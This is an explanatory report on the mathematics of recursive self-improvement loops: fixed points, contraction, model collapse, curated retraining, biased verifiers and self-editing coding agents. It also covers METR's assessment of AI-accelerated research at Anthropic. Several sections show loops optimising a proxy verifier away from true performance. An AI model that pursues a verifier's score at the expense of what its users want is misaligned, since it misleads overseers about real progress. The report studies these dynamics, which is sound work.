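# How robust are the fixed points of recursive self-improvement?

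## What a self-improvement loop is and what it means for one to settle

A self-improving AI system helps make its own next version. Either it or another program proposes a change to the system, a check scores the change, and the change stays if the score is good enough. The next round starts from the changed system. This repeated cycle is a *self-improvement loop*. Writers often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for loops in which the improved version also does the improving in the next round, and some reserve it for the extreme case of an AI that builds its successor without human help.

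The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts that followed. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, rewrote its own rules of thumb but depended heavily on its user to read the results and discard rules that had gone bad. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward.

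Large language models made the idea practical, because a system can now change itself by writing text and code instead of searching through raw numbers. Research followed quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026, though its search favoured recent work.

### The parts of the loop

Every such loop has four parts. The *current system* is whatever is in use when the round begins. The *proposer* produces candidate changes, and in many loops it is the current system, prompted to criticise or rewrite its own code. The *verifier* scores the candidates. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a model trained to predict ratings) or a language model acting as judge. The *adoption rule* uses the scores to determine which candidates to keep, for instance "keep the best of ten" or "keep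 anything that beats the current system and that an engineer has approved".

The verifier and the adoption rule can fail separately. A sound test suite does little good if the rule adopts a candidate after one lucky run. The rule can also undo changes it has already adopted. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" let a learning program modify itself freely, then undid modifications that had not improved long-term reward.

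The verifier matters most for the rest of this report because it defines "better" inside the loop. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement in terms of the verifier and trace the failures they catalogue to this dependence. The builders want *true performance* from the system, and the verifier score is a proxy for it that varies in accuracy.

A loop may change three things:

- The weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the model: STaR trains a language model on reasoning that the model itself generated.
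- The scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and code around the model: the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own code while the model it calls stays the same.
- The memory, which is what the system stores between tasks: Reflexion has an agent write down in words why an attempt failed and read the note before it tries again.

Ren and colleagues write the system at time *t* as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Memory is worth treating separately from the rest of the scaffold because it can change after every task without anyone deciding to update it. Changes to the scaffold are usually quick and easy to reverse, while changes to the weights cost more, take longer and affect everything the model does. Text that the system holds only while it works on one task, and then discards, is part of neither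 the weights nor the scaffold.

Loops also differ in how much human review they get. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may do the scoring while people audit the results and control deployment, or the loop may run with no human review. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the work they surveyed in the second group.

### How far real loops had come by late 2026

At the AI companies, people still directed most of the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an AI that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the merged code by May, but choosing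 which problems to work on was harder to hand over. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI was aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, working mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

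That estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have gained at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the multiple drops to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondhand summary. Staff who used the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, but those figures come from informal polls and interviews and seem inconsistent with a doubling in measured progress. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that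 METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that drawback in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research and said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, and did not claim to have observed the effect in current models.

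### Fixed points and plateaus

To ask where a loop ends up, it helps to treat one whole round as a function. Write *x* for the system and *F* for everything a round does to it, so that

*x*(next round) = *F*(*x*(this round)).

*F* is the *update map*. Ren and colleagues use a more general version, in which the next system depends on all earlier versions and on the tasks at hand. The simple form still works if *x* includes everything the next round reads, such as an archive of old versions, and if the tasks, the verifier and the adoption rule stay the same from round to round. Most proposers also involve chance, so in practice *F* gives a range of possible successors, and "the next system" means the typical one.

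A research laboratory does not meet those conditions, because it hires people, buys chips and changes its research goals between one model and the next. It also does not seem close to settling. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would halt Anthropic's progress within twelve months, although METR held this conclusion loosely and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. The definitions below suit smaller loops with one verifier and a fixed list of tasks.

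A *fixed point* is a system *x* that the update map *F* leaves unchanged, so *F*(*x*) = *x*. A fixed point need not be a good system. If the proposer proposes no changes, or the adoption rule rejects them all, the initial system is already a fixed point.

A *stable fixed point* is one to which the loop returns after a small disturbance to the system. Some fixed points are not stable. For example, the rule "double the number" leaves 0 unchanged, so 0 is a fixed point, but a number moved from 0 to 0.01 grows to 0.02, then 0.04, and never returns to 0.

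A *plateau* is a stretch of rounds in which the verifier score stops rising. A loop at a fixed point is on a plateau, but a loop on a plateau is often not at a fixed point. For example, suppose a coding agent passes all fifty of its tests, and the rule accepts any rewrite that scores at least as well as the current version. The score cannot rise any further, but the code may keep changing every night without affecting it.

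Chen and colleagues call improvement against an unchanging outside verifier "convergent", and loops that also rewrite their own standard of improvement "divergent in principle". This is a reasonable way to sort the literature, but it doesn't prove whether a given loop will converge. An unchanging verifier gives the loop something definite to settle on, but whether the loop reaches it depends on how it updates at each step.

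### A loop that settles in the wrong place

Suppose a chatbot has one adjustable quantity, the level of detail in its answers. The starting system is at 0. Readers are best served at 1.0. The verifier is a judge model with a taste for long answers, and its score peaks at 1.4. Each round moves the chatbot halfway from where it is to 1.4:

*F*(*x*) = *x* + ½(1.4 − *x*) = 0.7 + ½*x*.

Setting *F*(*x*) = *x* gives *x* = 1.4, the only fixed point. Let the verifier score be minus the distance from 1.4, so a perfect score is 0.

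| Round | Level of detail | Distance from the best value, 1.0 | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.225 | −0.175 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 0.3125 | −0.0875 |
| In the limit | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The verifier score rises in every round, but the chatbot improves for only the first two. It comes within 0.05 of the best value, then gets steadily worse as its distance from that value grows towards 0.4. It still ends up closer to what readers want than it was at the start, so someone who compared only the first and last versions would see an improvement and miss the decline.

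Checking that the two columns agree in the early rounds does not help much either. The verifier score and the true performance improve together over the first two rounds, so anyone who checked the judge against real readers then would have concluded that it was fine. The usual stopping rule also fails. The gains in verifier score shrink from 0.7 to 0.35, 0.175 and 0.0875, so a team that stops once a round gains less than 0.1 stops after round 4, at a score of 1.3125. To stop at round 2, the team would need an *outside evaluation*, a measurement that the loop never uses to choose its updates.

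The example assumes its conclusion, because it puts the judge's peak 0.4 away from the readers' peak and the loop then finds the judge's peak. Experiments are needed to measure how large such gaps are in real systems. Real systems also have far more than one number to adjust, and a real verifier may have many peaks or none.

### Three questions that people run together

"The loop has converged on a robust solution" can mean at least three things, and the chatbot shows that they come apart.

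The fixed point here is stable, meaning that the loop returns to it after a disturbance. If the settled chatbot is pushed from 1.4 down to 1.2, the following rounds take it to 1.3 and then 1.35, halving the disturbance each time. The drawback is that the loop also pulls a system away from where it should be. If someone sets the chatbot to the correct value of 1.0, the next round moves it to 1.2.

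How well the settled system performs on other tasks depends on the tasks, and stability has no bearing on it. For the original readers, the loop cut the distance from the best value from 1.0 to 0.4. For people who want brief answers, with a best value of 0.5, the loop raised the distance from 0.5 to 0.9, making the chatbot worse for them. Specialists with a best value of 1.6 gain more than the original readers, since their distance falls from 1.6 to 0.2.

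When the verifier changes, the settled point moves one for one with the peak of the verifier's score. If the chatbot's judge is replaced with one whose score peaks at 1.1, the chatbot settles at 1.1. How quickly the loop recovers from a disturbance doesn't affect where it settles. If each round covered nine tenths of the remaining distance instead of half, disturbances would shrink tenfold per round, but the loop would still settle where the judge's score peaks.

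The one-for-one movement is specific to this loop. Many training methods also hold the system near its starting point, so suppose each round also pulls the chatbot a quarter of the way back to 0. It then settles where the two pulls balance, at two thirds of the judge's peak. That is about 0.93 with the first judge, which is close to ideal, and about 0.73 with the second, whose peak is nearer to what readers want. The chatbot ends up worse with the better judge because the first judge's bias towards length had been offsetting the pull towards the start.

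## Predicting where a loop will end up

For some update maps, we can prove before running a loop whether it will settle, where, and how much the end point depends on the verifier. Most of the relevant theorems concern generative models, which produce text or images, in loops where each version trains on the previous version's output.

### Contraction

Put two different systems through the same round and compare the distance between them before and after. If a round always leaves at most a fixed fraction *c* of that distance, and *c* is below 1, the update map is a *contraction*:

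distance(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × distance(*x*, *y*), with *c* < 1.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds approach it from any starting system. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem. There cannot be two fixed points, because both would stay where they are and the distance between them would not shrink. A fixed point exists because each step is at most *c* times as long as the step before, so the steps add up to a finite total and the system approaches a limit. (This requires a space of systems without gaps, such as lists of real-valued weights.) Ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance to the fixed point when *c* = 0.5, but may remove only 40% when *c* = 0.95.

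An observer can also use the factor *c* to judge whether a small step means the loop is close to its fixed point. After a step of length *s*, the remaining distance is at most *s* × *c*/(1 − *c*). This limit equals the length of the last step when *c* is 0.5 and is nineteen times that length when *c* is 0.95.

Few real update maps contract everywhere. For example, the rule "square the number" has fixed points at 0 and 1. Starting from 0.9, it gives 0.81, then 0.66, and approaches 0. Starting from 1.1, it gives 1.21, then 1.46, and grows without limit. The slope of the rule at a fixed point determines whether nearby values move toward that point or away from it. Here the slope is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1.

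For a system with many adjustable numbers, the *Jacobian* takes the place of the slope. It is the table *J* = ∂*F*/∂*x*, which shows how much each number in the next system changes when each number in the current one changes slightly. The norm ‖*J*‖ is the largest factor by which *J* can stretch a small disturbance. If ‖*J*‖ < 1 at a fixed point, the loop returns there from any system close enough to it. The loop also returns under the weaker condition that every eigenvalue of *J* is below 1 in absolute value, though a disturbance may then grow for a few rounds before it dies away. Neither condition shows how close the system must be.

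### Model collapse and the value of real data

In 2023, groups led by Ilia Shumailov and Sina Alemohammad repeatedly trained generative models on the models' own output and found that quality fell from round to round, an effect called *model collapse*. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose et al., 2023) proves that this happens to the simplest generative model, a bell curve. The first curve is fitted to data, and each later curve is fitted to samples drawn from the one before. On average, the spread of the curve shrinks geometrically to zero.

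The shrinkage comes from sampling. A finite sample slightly understates the spread on average, and the next curve is fitted only to that sample, so it can't correct the error. In one dimension, with 100 samples a round, the expected standard deviation falls by about 0.25 per cent per round and halves in about 275 rounds. With 10 samples, it halves in about 25 rounds. With unlimited samples, the new curve would equal the old one, so every curve would be a fixed point and none would attract its neighbours. The loop has *c* = 1, so sampling errors accumulate instead of dying out.

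Real data can supply the pull. Bertrand and colleagues study a loop in which every round trains on the same *n* real examples plus λ*n* examples from the current model, so λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data. They prove that the loop is locally stable around the best model if

λ(1 + *L*ε/α) < 1/2.

The condition involves three properties of the model and the data:

- ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model that the architecture can represent, so a perfect architecture has ε = 0.
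- α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values.
- *L* limits how much the curvature of the fit can differ between one example and a slightly different one.

The ratio *L*ε/α therefore compares the harm that imperfect synthetic data can do with the strength of the pull from real data. If the ratio is 0.5, the condition becomes 1.5λ < 0.5, or λ < 1/3, so synthetic data must make up less than a quarter of the mix. The proof also shows that the Jacobian satisfies ‖*J*‖ ≤ *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the left-hand side of the condition. At λ = 0.2 this bound is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so each round near the best model removes more than half of the remaining distance to it. At λ = 1/3 the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees that the distance shrinks.

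The limit of a quarter comes from that proof, and the loop itself may tolerate more synthetic data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) loosened the condition to λ < α/(2*L*ε), provided that *L*ε < α. With the same ratio of 0.5, this allows any λ below 1, so synthetic data may make up almost half of the mix. Both conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that either is necessary. Both also assume unlimited samples and a starting model close to the best one. Bertrand and colleagues show that with finite samples, the loop stays within a distance of the best model that is roughly one round's error multiplied by 1/(1 − *c*).

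Their experiments used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, trained on 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 70,000 faces (FFHQ). Without real data, the models deteriorated. With real data, the photograph model stayed stable at every ratio up to λ = 1, but the face model did so only while λ was below about 0.5. *L*, ε and α are hard to measure for networks of this size, so the experiments support the general pattern more than the exact threshold.

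Nothing in this loop selects better outputs, so the loop can at most preserve what the model learned from the real data, which is not enough for self-improvement.

### When people choose what to keep

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. Enlarged pictures then end up in datasets for later models. Ferbach and colleagues represent this process with a curator who picks one of *K* outputs from the current model. The chance of picking an output is proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is its reward, and the next model trains only on the picks.

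When *K* is large, a round multiplies the probability of each output by *e*^*r* and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After *t* rounds the factor is *e*^(*tr*). Suppose 1% of the initial outputs have a reward one point higher than the rest. Outputs with the higher reward make up 60% of the total after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could produce. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the variance of *e*^*r*, so improvement continues until all outputs score the same. Any model whose outputs all have equal reward is a fixed point, so the loop has many fixed points and is not a contraction. It still converges, but the starting model determines which fixed point it reaches.

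They tested this on CIFAR-10, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing aeroplanes. Even when they rewarded confidence in any of the ten classes, the class proportions became steadily more unequal, because the classifier assigns higher confidence to some classes than others. Adding real data, with λ = 1/2, kept the proportions roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

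*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to curators who disagree by adding a random personal term to each reward. When curators choose from a very large number of candidates and the model is retrained only on their picks, the loop favours outputs with the highest average *e*^*r*, which may not be those with the highest average reward. Suppose output A always receives one point, while output B receives two points in half of all judgements and none in the rest. Both have the same average reward, but the average *e*^*r* is 2.7 for A and 4.2 for B, so the loop drives out A, which everyone liked, and keeps B, which divided opinion.

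Mixing in enough reference data, such as real data or output from the original model, restores a single end point. Zhao and colleagues show that with *K* candidates and a reference share *s* above (*K* − 1)/*K*, the update is a contraction with factor *K*(1 − *s*). With four candidates, the reference data must exceed 75% of the mix. The factor is 0.8 at 80% and 0.4 at 90%. The threshold is high because the proof covers the worst case, in which a difference in any one candidate changes the pick. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the threshold for a finite *K*.

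Reference data also affects how much the end point depends on the reward. Zhao and colleagues find that without reference data, the loop is unstable to bounded changes in the reward. For example, if two answers are nearly tied, with rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, the loop eventually eliminates the first. If the first answer's reward is raised by 0.02, the loop eliminates the second instead.

### Retraining on verified data

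Many verifiers apply a fixed standard instead of picking favourites from a batch. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse such a loop in linear regression, where they can derive the end point exactly. Real data follow the rule *y* = *z*·θ\* + noise, where *z* is a list of inputs and θ\* holds the true coefficients. The builders fit a first model θ to a small set of real data and then set that data aside. Each round has three steps:

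1. The current model generates outputs *y* for chosen inputs *z*, adding noise of the same size σ as in the real data.
2. The verifier accepts an example if |*y* − *z*·*v*| ≤ *r*‖*z*‖ + *s*, and rejects it otherwise.
3. The builders fit a new θ to the accepted examples alone.

Here *v* is the verifier's own estimate of the coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", *r* sets the verifier's tolerance, and *s* is an allowance for noise. The verifier returns only yes or no, so the builders never see *v*. The distance between *v* and θ\* is the verifier's bias.

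With one coefficient, the model's outputs form a bell curve around θ, and the verifier removes everything outside an interval centred on *v*. If θ is below *v*, the verifier removes more of the lower tail, so the average of the remaining outputs is above θ and the new estimate moves towards *v*. If θ = *v*, the cut is symmetrical and the average does not change. The slope of the update map equals the variance of the trimmed curve divided by that of the full curve. Trimming reduces variance, so the slope is below 1 everywhere and the map is a contraction.

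The width of the interval sets the speed. Working out the slope for three widths gives:

| Half-width of the accepted interval | Share accepted once the loop has settled | Contraction factor | Rounds to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 68% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2σ | 95% | 0.77 | 3 |
| 3σ | 99.7% | 0.97 | 26 |

The loop goes to *v* in every row, and a stricter verifier gets it there sooner. For the full problem, with many coefficients, Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from *v* shrinks by a factor of *c*² per round, apart from a noise term that falls as the synthetic sample grows. If the sample grows without limit from round to round, the distance goes to zero. If the sample size stays fixed, the model keeps fluctuating around *v*.

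The effect of this on true performance depends on how biased the verifier is, and Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. With an unbiased verifier, the model reaches the truth, but this takes more than one round even with unlimited synthetic data. With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first because the filter removes random errors left over from the small real dataset, then levels off or gets worse as the bias begins to dominate. A strongly biased verifier leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

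The boundary between "mild" and "strong" bias depends on the starting model. In the long run the squared error equals the verifier's squared bias, so the loop improves on the starting model only if the squared bias is smaller than that model's squared error. With eight coefficients, standardised independent inputs and noise of size 1, a first fit to 100 real examples has an expected squared error of about 0.09, so the break-even bias is about 0.3. With 1,000 real examples, the break-even bias falls to about 0.09. A verifier with a bias of 0.2 would therefore improve the model fitted to 100 examples but worsen the one fitted to 1,000.

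The result also holds only if the verifier rejects values that are too high as well as values that are too low. Yi and colleagues show that if it rejects only values that are too low, the estimate has no fixed point and drifts upwards without limit. The drift slows, and once the estimate is three noise standard deviations above the cut-off, each round adds only about 0.004 standard deviations, which would look like a plateau on a chart. A judge that penalises short answers but never long ones is a one-sided verifier of this kind.

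The model assumes, as a simplification, that the generator adds noise of size σ in every round, whatever the verifier accepted last time. The outputs therefore can't lose their spread, which makes the model more optimistic than practice. In the bell-curve example, the loop re-estimated the spread each round, and the spread vanished.

### Does the prediction hold for real networks?

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression. Over 60 rounds with a verifier bias of 1, the model converged to the verifier's centre instead of the truth, and it converged faster with stricter verifiers. Random inputs and differently shaped acceptance regions gave similar results. These simulations confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about neural networks.

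In an image experiment, they trained a small generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained a second network, the verifier, to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they retrained the generator on the 10% of its images that the verifier rated most real. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best generator reached a Fréchet inception distance (a comparison of the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) of 21.17, while a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined, and retraining without a verifier made the images much worse.

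A second measure, a loss based on how probable the generator makes real test images (lower is better), improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real data. The Fréchet score kept improving in those later rounds. The verifier selected for realistic appearance, so the images kept looking more realistic even as the loss worsened. Runs that added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round ended at about the same loss, so adding more images changed only how quickly the loop reached it.

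As the theory predicts, the starting point mattered. When the generator had already trained on all 60,000 images, the same kind of filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved its Fréchet score.

For text, they used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while scores from a run without filtering barely changed. This is weaker support for the theory because the experiment could hardly reveal a biased end point. The verifier used human reference summaries, and the test used the same word-overlap measure.

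Nobody can locate the verifier's centre in either network experiment, because the corresponding weights are unknown. The selection rule also differs, because "keep the top 10%" rejects nine in ten images however good they become, so it is closer to curation than to a fixed acceptance interval. The loss of variety that Ferbach and colleagues predict is therefore a risk here, and Yi and colleagues report that their verifier disproportionately rejected digits that were harder to generate.

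### How far the end point moves when the verifier changes

Let *T*(θ, *v*) be the system that comes out of a round when θ goes in and *v* describes the verifier. The fixed point θ̂ satisfies θ̂ = *T*(θ̂, *v*). Change *v* slightly, and the fixed point must change so that the equation still holds:

dθ̂/d*v* = (∂*T*/∂θ)(dθ̂/d*v*) + ∂*T*/∂*v*.

Solving for the movement of the fixed point gives

dθ̂/d*v* = (*I* − ∂*T*/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂*T*/∂*v*,

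where *I* is the identity matrix. The last factor, ∂*T*/∂*v*, is the effect of the new verifier on a single round. The inverse adds up what remains of that effect in later rounds. With *J* for ∂*T*/∂θ, it equals *I* + *J* + *J*² + …, a sum that converges when the fixed point is stable.

Two loops with the same contraction factor can respond very differently to a change in the verifier. Suppose first that the verifier sets a target *v* and each round covers part of the distance to it, so *T* = *c*θ + (1 − *c*)*v*. The immediate effect of a change in *v* is 1 − *c* times the change, and later rounds multiply that effect by 1/(1 − *c*). These factors cancel for any *c* below 1, so the end point moves as far as *v* does. This is why the chatbot's end point moved one for one with its judge's peak. Yi and colleagues' verifier works the same way. Moving its whole interval by 0.1 moves the end point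 by 0.1, while moving only one edge by 0.1 moves the midpoint, and therefore the end point, by 0.05.

Suppose the verifier adds a push in every round, while some other part of training pulls the system back towards its starting point at zero, so that *T* = *c*θ + *v*. The immediate effect of a change in *v* is 1, so the multiplier applies in full. If the push grows by 0.1, the end point moves by 0.2 when *c* is 0.5 and by 2 when *c* is 0.95. A judge that compares answers with a reference answer sets a target, whereas one that prefers the longer of any two answers adds a push. With the second kind of judge, a weak pull towards the original model lets a slight preference for length build up into a large one.

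Many loops fall in between. The chatbot that moved halfway to its judge's peak but also a quarter of the way back to zero had *J* = 1/4 and an immediate effect of 1/2, which gives the movement of two thirds found earlier. A system with many parameters can be firm in some directions and sensitive in others. It is sensitive in the directions where it settles slowly, because the eigenvalues there are close to 1 and a steady push accumulates over many rounds.

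The formula holds for small changes and smooth update maps. It fails if *J* has an eigenvalue of 1, because the inverse does not exist. This happens in curation without reference data, which has many fixed points.

### Noise in the generator and the verifier

The results so far treat noise as an error around a predictable path, but noise can also stop a loop from improving at all. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives a condition for a single update to raise true performance on average. He splits the update into a useful part, which points in the direction of steepest improvement, and random errors from the generator and the verifier. The expected gain is positive if

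*a* > (η*L*/2)(*a*² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V)).

The alignment *a* measures how well the verifier's preferred direction matches true improvement, η is the step size, and *L* now bounds the curvature of the true score. SNR(G) and SNR(V) are the signal-to-noise ratios of the generator and the verifier, each calculated as the squared size of the true improvement signal divided by the variance of that component's error.

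If *a* = 1 and η*L* = 0.5, the two noise terms must add up to less than 3. A generator with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 contributes 2. If the model judges its own answers with the same amount of noise, the total is 4 and the condition fails. An outside verifier with a ratio of 2 adds only 0.5, so the total is 2.5 and the condition holds. Chojecki concludes that strengthening the verifier is usually the best remedy for a stalled loop. Smaller steps would also work in this example, since halving η raises the limit from 3 to 7, which is above the self-judging model's total of 4.

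The condition assumes that the verifier's systematic error is negligible and that its random errors are independent of the generator's. A model judging its own answers is likely to violate both assumptions, since it can repeat a mistake from the answer when judging it. Smaller steps do not remove these shared errors. The condition also covers only one small step and does not establish convergence. As a system approaches its best performance, the improvement signal shrinks and the signal-to-noise ratios fall with it, so for a fixed step size the condition stops guaranteeing improvement before performance peaks.

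### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold breaks most of these assumptions. Using the Jacobian requires that small changes have small effects, but one altered character can stop a program from running. Contraction is also hard to satisfy if distance is the number of characters that differ. Different programs are at least one character apart, so a contraction would have to turn any two programs that differ by one character into the same program in the next round. A better distance might be the share of tasks on which two agents behave differently, but nothing guarantees that a round of rewriting shrinks it.

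Such a loop can still settle if its score can rise only a limited number of times. Suppose a reliable suite of fifty tests scores the agent, and the adoption rule accepts only rewrites that pass more tests than the current version. The score can rise at most fifty times, so the agent must eventually stop changing. This holds even if the loop is not a contraction, but it does not guarantee that every run ends at the same point. One run may stop at 38 tests because the proposer never finds the next improvement, while another may reach 45 after a different early edit. If the scores are noisy, a version that scores well by luck can also block better candidates later.

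Changing the verifier has uneven effects here. Suppose one candidate passes 41 of 50 tests and another passes 40. Replacing one test that both fail with another changes nothing if both fail the new test too. Adding two tests that only the second candidate passes reverses the choice, and every later round then builds on different code. The sensitivity formula does not apply to such jumps. Builders also cannot safely extrapolate from the first few rounds, because the agent often proposes its own edits, and an edit that improves how it searches its code changes how large the next improvements will be.

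One version of contraction is still usable despite randomness. Imagine many copies of the loop, and track the proportion of copies at each possible agent. Suppose every copy has a 5% chance of restarting from the original agent in each round. Any difference in these proportions between two sets of copies then shrinks to at most 95% of its previous size each round, however erratic the edits are, as long as the tasks, the verifier and the other rules stay fixed. Like reference data for retrained models, restarts make the long-run mix of agents independent of where the copies began. But they also throw away progress, because in the long run the average copy has had only nineteen rounds since its last restart.

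## Checking whether a loop has really settled

The theorems cover few of the loops that people run, so builders usually have to measure whether a loop has settled. A plateau in the verifier score is not enough to show this, because the loop may still be rewriting itself to no effect, moving in a cycle, or about to start improving again.

### What to record in each round

Three measurements separate most of these cases:

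- *Verifier score.* Record the score of the version in use as well as the best score so far. The best score so far can never fall, so it hides any decline.
- *Change in the system.* For a prompt or a program, use the share of words or lines that differ between the old and new versions. For weights, use the length of the difference divided by the length of the old weights.
- *Change in behaviour.* Run both versions on the same probe tasks and count the share on which their results differ. Keep these tasks out of the loop.

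The behaviour measurement needs a baseline, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two runs of the same version disagree on 6% of the probe tasks. If the old and new versions disagree on 7%, that is little evidence that the update changed anything.

Once the score is flat, the other two measurements narrow down the explanation:

| System | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
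|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A fixed point, or a proposer that has not yet found the next acceptable change |
| Changing | Unchanged | Rewording, or edits to parts that the tasks never use |
| Changing | Changing | Movement among systems that the verifier scores equally |
| Unchanged | Changing | A change outside the recorded system, such as a new version of the model behind it |

It takes many rounds to tell a fixed point from a run of bad luck by the proposer. If the proposer has a 10% chance of finding an acceptable change in each round, it will find none in ten rounds 35% of the time. That probability doesn't fall below 5% until 29 rounds. A loop can also stall because its tests are too weak to justify accepting a real improvement.

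Comparing each version only with the one before it misses two patterns. Small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one, called *drift*. The system can also change a lot in every round but keep returning to earlier states, called a *cycle*. Comparing each new version with the starting system reveals drift, and comparing it with all earlier versions reveals a cycle.

### Why a bounded score must level off

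Suppose the score cannot exceed 1 and never falls. If it starts at 0.6, future gains can total at most 0.4, so at most 40 rounds can gain 0.01 or more. The gains must therefore shrink towards zero, whatever the loop is doing.

Even if this argument holds, the gains can come at any time, so the score can rise again after twenty flat rounds. The score also does not have to level off near its maximum. For example, gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, so a score that starts at 0.6 never passes 0.8. There can also be any number of changes that leave the score the same.

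The level at which the score plateaus depends on which changes the agent can make. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, call these its reachable set of edits. They argue that repeated revision runs into diminishing returns while this set stays fixed, and can escape them only if the set keeps growing. The set might grow without any retraining, which could end a plateau. In one of their examples, an agent writes a script that isolates tests from each other and keeps it for later rounds, which lets the agent check patches it could not check before.

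A growing set of edits can prolong or restart the gains, but it cannot keep them above a fixed size forever when the quality score stops at 1. The proof shows that if every round gains at least some fixed amount, quality must eventually pass any ceiling, which is impossible with such a score. Gains of that size could continue forever only if the measure of quality had no maximum.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that frozen weights impose a ceiling, however good the scaffold becomes. Neither this assumption nor the claim that a rewritten scaffold can enlarge the reachable set has been proved, and they present both as open to testing. If both hold, a loop with frozen weights must eventually level off, but its score may still jump along the way. Builders should therefore log new tools and other scaffold changes next to the score, because a plateau reached with one set of tools may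 end when the agent gets new ones.

### Shrinking gains in coding agents

To see how gains shrink, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real GitHub issues from the public collection SWE-bench Lite. They used two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, the agent received its previous patch, that patch with a list of the tests that still failed, or no information about its previous attempt. They ran each combination of issue, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs in all, and measured the share of tests that passed.

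Before relying on their scorer, they tested it on patches already known to be correct, and these patches failed on 23 of the 50 tasks in the first sample. Faults in the scorer would have made any agent's score on those tasks level off below the maximum. They fixed the two faults that affected several tasks and replaced the tasks that the scorer could not run. Replacing those tasks probably made the final set easier than the full benchmark.

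With Haiku, the average gain in each task's best score so far fell from 0.097 in the second round to 0.036 in the third and 0.033 in the fourth. With Sonnet, it fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. The gains shrank, as they should if the argument is right, but they could have shrunk for at least three other reasons.

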